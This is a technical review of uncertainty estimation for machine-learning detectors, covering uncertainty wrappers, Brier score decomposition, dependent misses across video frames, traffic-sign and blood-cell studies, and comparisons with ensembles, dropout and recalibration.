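The tree's stated values were also close to the observed ones. The square root of its unreliability is 0.026, so the typical gap was 2.6 percentage points. Almost all of this gap came from overestimating uncertainty, and overconfidence made up only about 0.1% of the unreliability. The 99.99% confidence level should produce roughly this gap, since in a tree with 160 leaves of about 2,500 calibration cases each, the upper bounds would typically lie 2.6 points above the observed rates.

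The total Brier score compares each estimate with its own outcome and does not depend on any grouping, so it is the safest column for comparing the models. The forest's score is 0.0027 better than the tree's, or about 2%. Gerber and colleagues report no margin of error for this difference, and consecutive images are not independent, so it could be smaller or larger if the test were repeated. The gap between the tree and the soft models is much wider, because smoothing with soft trees lost half of the improvement that the ordinary tree had achieved.

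Too much blurring may be the cause. In the fuzzy example, half of the estimate for a pedestrian at 8.76 metres comes from a branch centred on 15.14 metres, where the detector may behave quite differently. Averaging several fuzzy or soft trees gave slightly worse scores than the single trees. Restricting soft trees to one factor per split may also have reduced their accuracy, but the study did not include the original version for comparison.

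### Why the smooth models look overconfident

In the other three columns, the ordinary tree has almost no unreliability but a lot of unspecificity, and the smooth models appear to be the reverse. Gerber and colleagues conclude that smoothing increases the resolution, makes the estimates less reliable and biases them towards overconfidence. However, well-calibrated models would produce the same numbers if the calculation treated nearly every case as its own group.

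Suppose ten pedestrians are in the same kind of situation and the detector misses three of them. One estimator gives an uncertainty of 0.3 for all ten. Another gives 0.3001 for the first pedestrian, 0.3002 for the second and so on up to 0.3010. The difference between the two estimators has no practical effect.

| Stated uncertainty | Groups | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
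|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for all | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3001 to 0.3010 | 10 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

In the second row, each of the three missed pedestrians forms a separate group and adds about 0.7² = 0.49 to the overconfidence. Together they contribute about 0.15 after division by ten. A change in the fourth decimal place makes a perfectly calibrated estimator look very unreliable.

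*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls the decomposition trivial if all predictions differ. The soft tree nearly reaches this case, with an unreliability of 0.16238 and a Brier score of 0.16239. The forest is a little further from it, presumably because pedestrians in similar situations often reach the same leaves in all its trees and so receive identical estimates.

The usual remedy is to sort the estimates into a limited number of ranges, or bins, before the calculation. Gerber and colleagues mention bins only for factor values such as distance, where binning speeds up growing the fuzzy trees.

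The soft tree's unspecificity of 0.00001 is also implausibly low, and is almost certainly an artefact of the grouping. If it were genuine, the developers could predict almost every miss from the recorded factors by replacing each stated value with the observed miss rate of its group. The ordinary tree uses the same factors and still has a Brier score of 0.12. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that decomposing scores from a finite sample makes recalibration look more beneficial than it is.

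Most of the apparent overconfidence also comes from scoring pedestrians in groups of one. In such groups, every missed pedestrian counts as overconfidence, because the stated probability of a miss was below 1, and every detected pedestrian counts as excessive caution. An estimator that gave every pedestrian a value very close to the true average miss rate of 28% would be well calibrated, yet overconfidence would make up 72% of its unreliability, because each miss adds a squared error of about 0.72² and each detection only about 0.28². The published shares are all lower than that, at 53% for the forest, 62% and 64% for the fuzzy models and 66% for both soft models, so they are not evidence that the models understate the danger.

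If nearly every group holds one case, the overconfidence comes only from missed pedestrians and the rest of the unreliability only from detected ones. Dividing each part by its share of pedestrians and taking the square root gives a typical uncertainty estimate for each group of pedestrians. This estimate is about 39% for missed pedestrians and 28% for detected ones with the soft tree, and about 54% and 27% with the forest. The soft tree's weakness therefore seems to be that it hardly distinguishes dangerous situations from harmless ones.

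The published figures are not enough to determine whether the smooth models were well calibrated, but a new analysis of the individual estimates could show this. One option in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* is to replace each estimate with the average of its bin. This gives an exact decomposition for the rounded estimates, but the result depends on the chosen bins. Another option is isotonic regression, which fits a curve from stated to observed error rates that never falls. It needs no bins and works even when every estimate is different.

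In a safety argument, the statistical guarantee on each leaf is a better reason to prefer the single tree than the unreliability column. A smoothed estimate mixes the bounds of several leaves, and no group of calibration cases corresponds to the mixture. In the soft split above, a pedestrian at the threshold gets 29.5%, but nobody has counted how often the detector misses pedestrians at exactly that distance, so the 99.99% confidence level of the leaves does not automatically carry over to the 29.5%. Developers could restore the guarantee by sorting the smoothed estimates into bins and calculating a binomial bound for each bin on fresh calibration data, but the estimates would then jump again at the edges of the bins.

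### Limits of the simulated evidence

The simulated images probably contribute to the high miss rate. YOLOv3 was trained on photographs, so it may recognize simulated people less well. Its score threshold of 0.5 also removes low-scoring boxes, and the model dates from 2018. In the study by Feifel and colleagues, no detector missed more than 0.29% of the clearly visible pedestrians nearby. That study used real street images and a much lower score threshold, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a detector for vehicles can have a miss rate far below 28%.

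A better detector would make the wrapper's task harder. With a miss rate of 28%, a tree can separate groups with miss rates of 5% and 93%. With a miss rate of 0.29%, the 402,040 calibration cases would contain fewer than 1,200 misses. If the tree had 160 leaves of equal size, even a leaf without a single miss would have an upper bound of 0.37% on its miss rate at 99.99% confidence, which is above the detector's average. The tree could still identify dangerous situations, but its bounds could no longer show that harmless ones are better than average. Developers would need more calibration data or fewer leaves.

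The simulator also gave the wrapper exact values for every factor, so the test could not show one of the main expected benefits of smoothing. Gerber and colleagues expected smooth transitions to make the estimates less sensitive to noisy measurements. Comparing the tree with the forest again, with realistic errors added to the distance, would be a fairer test of both.

A pedestrian was present in every case, so the results cover misses but not false detections. The cases also all fell within the scope, so they did not test the scope compliance model. The two pedestrian tests do not independently confirm each other, because Kläs and Jöckel took part in both and Gerber had helped to supply the dataset for the 2020 test.

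## Tests on image sequences and blood samples

The simulated pedestrian tests scored every image separately, but a vehicle's camera records the same person many times. A car at 30 km/h takes three seconds to cover 25 metres, and in that time a camera that records ten images per second captures a person ahead 30 times. One miss does little harm if the detector finds the person in the next image, but the car may hit someone whom the detector keeps missing until it is too late to brake.

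Some systems therefore evaluate a series of images before they react. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aircraft emergency braking system that looks for no-entry signs at airports. The system confirms a sign if enough of 12 images contain a detection, in any order. How often such a system overlooks a sign depends on whether the misses in individual images are spread over many signs or concentrated on a few.

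### How misses in neighbouring frames add up

If a detector misses 10% of people in any single frame, the probability that it misses a person in ten frames in a row can still vary widely.

| Assumption about the misses | Missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10 billion |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss with 80% probability | 0.1 × 0.8<sup>9</sup> = 1.3% |
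| The detector never finds 5% of persons and misses the others at random | 5% |
| All ten frames give the same result | 10% |

Multiplying the per-frame probabilities is correct only in the first case and understates the danger by a factor of more than 100 million in the second. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a model of the second kind, a two-state Markov chain, to make objects disappear for several frames in simulated drives.

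Misses persist because neighbouring frames give the network nearly the same input. A dark coat, fog or a parked van does not change within a tenth of a second. A miss rarely lasts for the whole approach, though, because the distance to the pedestrian changes. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical recorded example. The detector did not find the pedestrian until 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, and lost them again about a quarter of a second later.

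In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) show how much a safety argument can depend on independence. They calculated how often a lidar detector would miss a stopped car ahead for long enough to cause a crash. The vehicle's tracker, which links detections of the same object over time, drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, five more frames without braking lead to a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach.

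Outside crowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames, and Salay and colleagues used an upper bound of 6.7%. If the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,0.067^{\,l}\,0.933^{\,55-l}=1.15\times10^{-5},$$

or about one approach in 87,000. Salay and colleagues concede that independence fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector could never find one car in 1,000, the probability would be at least 0.1%, which is 87 times the calculated value. A frame-by-frame test would hardly reveal the problem, since these cars would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate.

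The software around the detector can add to the dependence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a pedestrian braking system in which a separate check rejects objects that look unlike the training data. Once rejected, an object stays rejected in all later frames, so a single wrong rejection of a pedestrian would last for the rest of the encounter.

Engineers have models for dependent failures, such as the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed share of failures to a common cause. However, the dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Developers can avoid estimating it by treating each approach to a person as one case, and counting an error if the detector has not found the person by the last moment at which braking would help. The binomial bound then applies directly to the failure to detect a person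 in time, but developers need far more recordings because each approach provides only one case.

### A wrapper that uses earlier outputs

The wrappers in the pedestrian tests used only the current image. Groß and colleagues added a buffer that stores the outputs and uncertainties for earlier images of the same traffic sign. The wrapper clears the buffer when the tracker detects a new sign. The system identifies the sign by a majority vote over the stored outputs and uses the most recent output to break ties.

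The wrapper also calculates four new quality factors from the buffer. In the table, *n* is the number of images so far, *o*<sub>j</sub> the output for image *j*, *u*<sub>j</sub> its uncertainty and *f* the result of the vote. The example is a series of five images that the model classifies as speed limits of 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50, with uncertainties of 10%, 10%, 30%, 5% and 5%.

| Factor | Formula | Example |
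|---|---|---|
| Ratio: share of outputs that agree with the vote | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}[o_j=f]$ | 0.8 |
| Length of the series | $n$ | 5 |
| Size: number of different outputs | Count of distinct values among $o_1,\dots,o_n$ | 2 |
| Cumulative certainty | $\sum_{j:\,o_j=f}(1-u_j)$ | 3.7 |

A second decision tree combines these factors with the conditions in the current image, such as rain or a dirty lens. Its leaves get their upper bounds from calibration data in the usual way, here at 99.9% confidence.

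Groß and colleagues compared this tree with three simple rules for combining the single-image uncertainties. The naïve rule multiplies them, which gives 0.00075% in the example. The opportune rule takes the lowest value, 5%, and the worst-case rule takes the highest, 30%. Even if errors were independent, the naïve rule would not fit a majority vote, because it estimates the probability that every output is wrong, and a vote can fail when only some are.

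The data came from 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs, each with 29 or 30 images taken as a car approached. Groß and colleagues used 522 series for training and 392 each for calibration and testing. They made 28 versions of every calibration and test series with different artificial weather and dirt, then took ten consecutive images from each version. Most conditions stayed the same throughout a series, as they would on a real approach.

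### Results for traffic signs

The model was wrong on 7.89% of single images. The vote reduced this to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth image. Part of the drop at the tenth image comes from the sign appearing larger as the car gets closer. The vote made no difference for the first two images, because a one-to-one tie goes to the most recent output.

The vote would have helped far more if the errors had been independent. A vote over ten images can fail only if at least five outputs are wrong. With independent errors and an error rate of 7.89% per image, that would happen in fewer than 0.06% of series. The vote's observed error rate was more than 60 times as high.

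The next table compares the uncertainty estimates. Its third column measures each one against an estimator that always gives the average error rate.

| Estimate | Brier score | Better than the average by | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 9% | 0.0651 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, ordinary wrapper | 0.0498 | 5% | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
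| Vote, naïve rule | 0.0490 | 7% | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, worst-case rule | 0.0588 | −12% | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, opportune rule | 0.0481 | 9% | 0.0466 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 32% | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Voting alone improved the Brier score from 0.0661 to 0.0498, mainly by lowering the variance from 0.0726 to 0.0526. The ordinary wrapper became less useful relative to the average. The four new factors lowered the score further to 0.0356 without changing any outputs, so this second improvement came entirely from better uncertainty estimates.

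Almost all of the naïve rule's unreliability is overconfidence. When Groß and colleagues sorted the estimates into ten equal groups, the naïve rule was overconfident in almost all of them, so the problem is real. Its measured unreliability may still be inflated, because multiplication produces many different values and therefore very small groups, which also inflated the figure for the smooth models in the pedestrian test. The worst-case rule was safe but so cautious that always stating the average would have scored better.

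The ratio was the most useful new factor. On its own, it lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, about 90% of the total gain. Size alone lowered it to 0.0431 and cumulative certainty alone to 0.0457, while length alone had no effect. Ratio and cumulative certainty together did as well as all four factors, so a developer could probably leave out size and length in a similar task.

The time-series wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high, and it gave that bound in just over half as many cases. The 99.9% confidence level needs some caution, though, because the 109,760 calibration images came from only 392 recorded series. If all images from one series gave the same result, even 392 series without an error could not support a bound below 1.7%. The images are less dependent than that because the weather differs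 across the 28 versions. The bounds also held on the 392 test series, where overconfidence was zero.

### Which factors carry over to tracked people

For a person the detector has already found, the ratio becomes the share of frames in which there is a detection where the tracker expects the person. Length is the number of frames since the first detection. The number of different outputs adds nothing, because the only outputs are "detected" and "not detected" and the ratio already shows whether both have occurred. Cumulative certainty can be the sum of the certainties in frames with a detection. These factors are particularly useful for identifying false detections, since a box that keeps reappearing in a plausible place is more likely to contain a person than one that appears once.

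When the detector misses a person, the system has to continue that person's track without a detection. Lyssenko and colleagues estimate the missing box's position from the boxes in the previous five frames, and they require at least two such boxes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) uses tracks without a matching detection as candidates for missed objects and uses track length to help judge each candidate. Some of these candidates are false, because trackers also produce duplicate tracks and loosely fitting boxes.

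How long a track should survive depends on whether misses persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a car that a tracker believes to exist with 99.9% probability. The detector misses 5% of cars per frame and now misses this one three times in a row. With independent misses, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability that the car is still there to

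$$\frac{0.05^3\times0.999}{0.05^3\times0.999+0.001}=11\%.$$

Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to persist from one frame to the next. The probability then falls only to 87.5%, so the vehicle would still allow for the car. In tests on 281 vehicles, the hidden state raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a simple lidar detector but only from 86.4 to 86.6 for a stronger one.

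None of this helps a person whom the detector has never found. Without a first detection, there is no track and nothing to put in the buffer, so all four factors lack a value and the scene looks the same as an empty street. *GateTrace* (2026), which examines how camera systems lose people who cross a marked line, suggests that such cases are not rare. One system missed 65 or 66 crossings by poorly visible people, depending on the run. In 20 of these crossings, no box could be linked to the person within a second of the crossing. Missed detections, inaccurate boxes and confusion between people are possible causes.

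Calibrating a time-series wrapper only on existing tracks would leave these people out of its error rates. The wrapper can still use conditions that the vehicle measures without detecting them, such as fog or a van that has hidden the same stretch of pavement for two seconds. None of these studies tested such a history of conditions.

### Wrappers for blood-cell classifiers

The medical study by Jöckel and colleagues tests the wrapper on a new task, using data from blood cells. Cells from one blood sample share an origin, as do the frames of one pedestrian, so the data have a similar kind of dependence. A flow cytometer sends the cells past a laser one at a time and measures the light they scatter and emit. Fluorescent antibodies, added beforehand, attach to particular cell types. Specialists normally identify the types by drawing boundaries in plots of these signals, and the study used their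 decisions as labels.

One of the four networks identified lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and the other three identified the subtypes B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 cells from each. Jöckel and colleagues assigned 33 donors' samples to training, 33 to calibration and 34 to testing.

Rain and distance are meaningless in this task, so they had to design new quality factors.

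| Group | What it describes | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Strength of the cell's light signals | The cell |
| Density | How many cells have similar signals | The whole sample |
| Homogeneity | Share of cells in the same cluster with the same answer | The whole sample |
| Percentile | Rank of the cell's signals within the sample | The whole sample |
| Output | The network's answer | The network |

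The density, homogeneity and percentile factors adapt to each new sample at runtime. A cell in a dense cluster of cells with the same answer is probably an easy case, while a cell between two clusters is more doubtful. Jöckel and colleagues used the network's answer either as another factor in the tree or to choose between separate trees for "yes" and "no".

The baseline in the next table used only the marker factors.

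| Cell type | Baseline Brier score | Best Brier score | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.00311 | 0.00255 | Marker and density, two trees |
| B cells | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | Marker and output |
| T cells | 0.00048 | 0.00039 | Marker and output |
| Natural killer cells | 0.00511 | 0.00429 | Marker, density and homogeneity, two trees |

Adding the network's answer improved the score for all four cell types, though the size of the improvement for T cells is uncertain because the published components do not add up to the Brier score. The sample-based factors helped only for lymphocytes and natural killer cells, where the networks made more errors. Poorly chosen factors could also worsen the score. With percentile factors, the score for natural killer cells worsened to 0.00588, even though the network's answer was included.

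The bounds were less dependable than in the traffic sign test. In the best version for natural killer cells, overconfidence made up 0.00024 of the unreliability of 0.00055. A single tree that used the same sample-based factors and the network's answer had a slightly worse Brier score, 0.00438, but less than half the overconfidence. The single tree would be the better choice where underestimating uncertainty does more harm than overestimating it.

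### From single cells to a whole sample

Doctors need to know what share of the cells belongs to each type, so Jöckel and colleagues added up the uncertainties of individual cells. The lower limit for the lymphocyte count is the sum of the certainties of all cells classified as lymphocytes. The upper limit is the number of these cells plus the uncertainties of all the others. Suppose the network classifies 20,000 of 65,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1% for each of them and 0.5% for each of the others. The limits are then 19,800 and 20,225 cells, or 30.5% and 31.1% of the sample.

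Most of these ranges contained the true share, and they tended to be wider where the network was further off. But the sum of the uncertainties limits only the average number of errors over many samples, so a few samples where errors concentrate can have far more than the range allows. In one test sample, the range was clearly too narrow, which Jöckel and colleagues suspect was partly due to dependence between cells in the calibration data. They consider independent data almost impossible to obtain because it would require an unrealistic number of blood samples.

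Plots of the uncertain cells helped explain why a range was wide. In one sample, the network had separated the cells sensibly and the specialist's boundary was less accurate. The wrapper had learned from specialists' labels, so its high uncertainty reflected likely disagreement with a specialist. In another sample, two cell types overlapped so much that only a new blood sample or different markers could have separated them. In the sample whose range was too narrow, the network was wrong, and the wrapper marked the right cluster but not all the affected cells.

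The decision tree, the calibration and the binomial bound needed little change for the new task, but the factors, the minimum leaf size and the method for combining single estimates depended on the application. A scope model would also need new inputs. Jöckel and colleagues did not build one, but they suggest using the usual range of the light signals and the patient's age.

A vehicle could use something similar to sample-based factors, for example by comparing the sharpness of the current image with that of earlier images from the same drive. It would have only the frames recorded so far, whereas a laboratory can wait until it has measured the whole sample. Neither experiment tested what a wrapper can do for an object that the model never reports, because the laboratory had an output for every cell in its data and Groß and colleagues had one for every traffic sign image.

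## Comparisons with uncertainty estimates from inside the model

A wrapper bases its estimate on conditions such as rain and distance, without using the network's internal calculations. Other methods obtain the estimate from the detector itself. Two master's theses tested such methods. *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) compared four of them on driving images, and *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection* (Mielke, 2025) studied two on artificially degraded photographs. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) dealt with detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects.

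### How a detector can estimate its own uncertainty

The simplest estimate is one minus the box's highest class score. The detector calculates each score from a raw number *z*, the logit. Recalibration changes this calculation after training. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the logit by a constant *T* that developers fit on labelled data:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A logit of 2 gives a score of 0.88 if *T* is 1 and 0.73 if *T* is 2. Platt scaling also adds an offset, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve. None of these functions reverses the order of two boxes of the same class, so they can make the scores match the share of correct detections more closely but can't rank correct boxes above false ones any better. Calibration can also be part of training. *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors* (Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp, 2025) proposes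 additional losses that calibrate either the highest class score or all of them.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times on one image. Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, stays on during operation, so each run gives a slightly different result. A large spread among the results suggests high uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. The networks process the same image, and their disagreement indicates uncertainty.

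Both theses measure this uncertainty with entropy. If *p* is the probability that a box contains a person rather than something else, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It is zero if *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 0.5. Suppose two networks examine the same box:

| Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
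| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

In the first row, both networks are uncertain, perhaps because a van hides most of the person, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second row, each network is fairly confident but their predictions conflict, which points to epistemic uncertainty, caused for example by an unfamiliar costume. The last column shows only the epistemic part. Developers still have to measure how often the detector errs at each level of entropy, because an entropy of 0.69 does not mean that 69% of such boxes are wrong.

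Evidential learning needs only one run. Hofstätter's version adds an output λ to the detector, which represents the amount of evidence for its class scores *c*<sub>k</sub>. With *K* classes, the uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{K}{K+\lambda\sum_k c_k}.$$

Without evidence, *u* is 1. With 80 classes, scores that add up to 1 and a λ of 320, it falls to 0.2. The formula comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. An unrelated method for black-box classifiers, also called an uncertainty wrapper, uses this distribution too, but it does not have the decision tree and binomial bounds of the wrapper described here.

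All these methods estimate uncertainty about the class. For the position of a box, a detector can have an additional output that predicts the variance σ² of each coordinate. Nobody has to label the variance, because the network learns it from its own position errors. For a true coordinate *y* and a predicted one *ŷ*, the training loss is

$$L=\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2.$$

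The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises an unnecessarily large one. If the squared error in some situation averages 9 square pixels, a predicted variance of 1 gives an average loss of 4.5, a variance of 9 gives 1.6, and a variance of 81 gives 2.3. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards the true value of 9. Ries and colleagues used a detector of this kind to scale their conformal boxes. The variance describes where the edges of a box may lie, but not whether the box contains a person.

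### What the estimates cost at runtime

Hofstätter added the class uncertainty methods to YOLO11n, a small detector for devices with little computing power. To save time, Hofstätter repeated only the part of the network that assigns classes. The ensemble used three copies of this part, and dropout ran it 15 times per image.

| Method | Images per second, graphics processor | Images per second, ordinary processor |
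|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 715 | 21.0 |
| Evidential output | 718 | 19.0 |
| Ensemble of three class parts | 518 | 16.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 15 runs | 213 | 6.8 |

The graphics processor was an A100, a data-centre model that few vehicles would carry. The evidential output's small lead in speed is not meaningful, because it was slower than the plain score in a second series of tests. Recalibration would add only a short calculation per box.

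Complete ensembles need far more computing resources. Mielke trained 20 separate YOLOv8n networks. In the thesis's benchmarks, one network takes 80 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and about 1 millisecond on an A100. Running all 20 in turn on the ordinary processor would take 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 13 metres. Training time and memory also increase twentyfold. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but Mielke also ran that network 20 times per image.

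Predicting the variance takes a single run but can make the detector worse. In Mielke's networks, the additional loss slowed training and lowered accuracy. Mielke reduced its weight to a tenth so that it would not dominate the other losses. A wrapper leaves the detector unchanged and adds almost no computing time.

### Tests on unfamiliar driving images

Hofstätter trained one set of models on Cityscapes and another on KITTI, both recorded mostly in good weather in Germany. The tests used two datasets of Cityscapes images with artificial fog or rain and two datasets of real drives in more varied conditions, BDD100K and nuImages. Four measures described detection quality and speed, and four described how well the uncertainty separated correct boxes from wrong ones.

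One of these four measures is the probability that a randomly chosen correct box has a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Another is the share of wrong boxes that pass when the uncertainty limit is set so that 95% of the correct boxes pass. The table shows averages over the four test datasets.

| Method | Correct box ranked as safer, trained on Cityscapes / KITTI | Wrong boxes that pass, trained on Cityscapes / KITTI |
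|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.90 / 0.90 | 51% / 58% |
| Evidential output | 0.90 / 0.89 | 53% / 61% |
| Ensemble | 0.83 / 0.79 | 74% / 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.82 / 0.80 | 72% / 72% |

The plain score also ranked first on the other two measures, with the evidential output close behind. Hofstätter concludes that complex methods often do no better than a simple baseline and advises against these versions of ensembles and dropout for real-time use. Even with the plain score, however, more than half of the wrong boxes passed the threshold that kept 95% of the correct ones.

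The comparison in the table is less clear than it looks, because the methods also used different formulas for uncertainty. The plain score and the evidential output used YOLO11n's scores, which are calculated separately for each class. The ensemble and dropout used an entropy based on softmax, which makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose one box has a logit of 2 for "person" and −6 for each of the other 79 classes, and another box has −2 and −10. Softmax gives "person" a probability of 97% in both cases, although the detector's own scores are 0.88 and 0.12. The entropy therefore ignores much of the evidence about whether the box contains anything, which matters for identifying false detections. A fairer test would apply the plain-score formula to the averaged scores of the ensemble and of dropout.

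The three parts of the ensemble also shared the rest of the network and started from the same pre-trained weights, so they probably disagreed less than separately trained networks would. Hofstätter adds that many settings remained untested and that methods designed to detect epistemic uncertainty might do better on images with entirely new kinds of objects.

All four uncertainty measures depend only on how the boxes are ranked by uncertainty. Halving every uncertainty would make the stated values wrong but leave the results unchanged. The thesis calls the plain score well calibrated, but these measures can't show that. They also don't count missed objects. The models' average recall, the share of objects found, was between 0.23 and 0.26 after training on Cityscapes and about 0.13 after training on KITTI. The results combine several types of road users, so results for persons alone could differ.

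### Tests on degraded photographs

Mielke avoided the problem of shared parts by training 20 complete networks, each from scratch, on the COCO photographs. For dropout, Mielke trained nine versions, one for each combination of three positions in the network and three dropout rates. The test images came from COCO and had five levels of added brightness, random noise, motion blur or pixelation.

Several runs produce several boxes for the same object, so the software first has to group the boxes. Mielke grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and kept a group only if at least half of the runs had contributed to it. A person found by nine of the 20 networks would therefore receive no uncertainty estimate. Yet such disagreement could help prevent misses, because it reveals a person whom a single network might overlook.

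The ensemble's uncertainty rose by only 7–10% between the original images and the brightest ones. With noise, the class uncertainty rose by about 45%, but the disagreement about box positions peaked at the third level and then fell. Mielke attributes this fall to survivorship bias, since only objects that the detector still finds can receive an estimate. A single network showed how few remained:

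| Images | Boxes per image | Average box diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.88 | 214 pixels |
| Strongest brightness | 3.38 | 238 pixels |
| Strongest noise | 0.08 | 406 pixels |

The boxes that the detector still produced in noisy images were larger and presumably belonged to easier objects, so the average uncertainty can fall just as the detector stops working. A wrapper calibrated for misses avoids this bias, but it could identify noisy images only if it had a measure of image noise.

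Dropout produced disagreement similar to the ensemble's only when applied to the final part of the network at a rate of at least 0.3. In earlier parts, it mostly gave lower values that hardly changed with the corruptions. Mielke found the ensemble more stable and better at capturing epistemic uncertainty. However, the thesis uses the ensemble as the reference and tests whether uncertainty rises with damage to the image, not whether uncertain boxes are wrong more often. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a vehicle could use either method to predict errors.

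### Recalibrated scores when conditions change

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured calibration directly. They used nuScenes for normal conditions and MultiCorrupt for conditions changed by disturbances such as fog, snow and sensor faults. They tested two detectors, PETR, which uses several cameras, and SECOND, which uses lidar. The next table gives the calibration error in normal conditions, measured by comparing the scores with how often and how precisely the boxes match real objects. The last column shows mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality for which higher is better.

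| Method | Calibration error, camera / lidar | Detection quality, camera / lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 27.2% / 17.4% | 38.3 / 54.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30.1% / 19.5% | 36.9 / 51.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.8% / 19.6% | 33.2 / 50.8 |
| Platt scaling for each class | 22.8% / 9.1% | 38.3 / 54.5 |
| Platt scaling with density | 22.4% / 8.8% | 38.4 / 54.4 |

Dropout and the ensemble were worse than the uncorrected score on both measures. The supplement to *Query2Uncertainty* attributes this to the difficulty of grouping boxes in scenes with many objects close together. Using 12 runs instead of six did not help. However, *Uncertainty Quantification Using Query-Based Object Detectors* (2022) reports that ensembles improved estimates of both location and class uncertainty for two other detectors.

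The difference was even larger for box positions, where variances that the detector learned in training described the errors much better than the differences between several runs did. The calibration error for the predicted spread of the box centre was 28.9 for the camera ensemble and 23.1 for the lidar ensemble. For the learned variances, it was between 3.4 and 6.9, depending on the detector and the loss. Rescaling these variances separately for each class reduced it to 1.7 for the camera and 1.5 for lidar.

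The new method in the last row of the table adapts the correction to each object. These detectors represent each candidate object with a query, a list of numbers that describes its location and appearance. The method estimates how common similar queries are in known data and adjusts the score or variance based on that estimate. If similar queries are rare, that suggests an unfamiliar object or condition. The developers choose the strength of the adjustment. A stronger adjustment helps when conditions change a lot, but it can overcorrect in normal ones.

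The density adjustment had a modest benefit under changed conditions. For the lidar detector, the average gap between score and observed frequency was 7.0 percentage points with ordinary Platt scaling and 6.8 with the adjustment. The adjusted version's gap was 2.2 points in normal conditions, so it still tripled. In snow, the adjustment slightly widened the gap, from 7.2 points to 7.4. It was more useful for box positions, where it lowered the average calibration error from 5.3 to 4.0, but it increased the error when the sensors were out of alignment.

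A wrapper with fog as a factor would instead handle this problem with an error rate measured in fog, which requires labelled calibration data from fog. The density method can react to conditions that nobody has labelled, but it has no measured error rate for them and gives no bound.

### Direct comparisons with wrappers

None of these detector tests included a wrapper. Jöckel and Kläs benchmarked wrappers against deep ensembles in 2021, but this was not an independent test, because Kläs and Lena Sembach had introduced the wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* in 2019. In the later comparison with conformal prediction, the wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities than an estimate from inside the model, but independent researchers have yet to confirm this advantage for person detection.

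Such a test would have to give both methods the same calibration data. A wrapper uses this data to estimate how often the model errs, but an ordinary ensemble doesn't use it at all, so calibration alone could explain a lower unreliability for the wrapper. Recalibrating the ensemble first would show whether weather and distance add anything to what the network can already extract from the image. The test should also include realistic sensor errors, which the simulated pedestrian test left out.

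### Choosing between the two kinds of estimate

An estimate from inside the model can distinguish between two people in the same leaf of a wrapper's decision tree. For example, the detector may give a person in a dark coat a lower score than one in a yellow jacket. The method also needs only the camera, not a rain sensor.

The main weakness of an uncertainty estimate from inside the model is that it depends on the same network as the output. Hofstätter shows a photograph of an underwater turtle that YOLO11n confidently labelled as a bird because it had no class for turtles. Several networks trained on the same images may agree on the same wrong answer. A wrapper can't recognise a turtle either, but a scope check based on the vehicle's position does not depend on how the network interprets the image.

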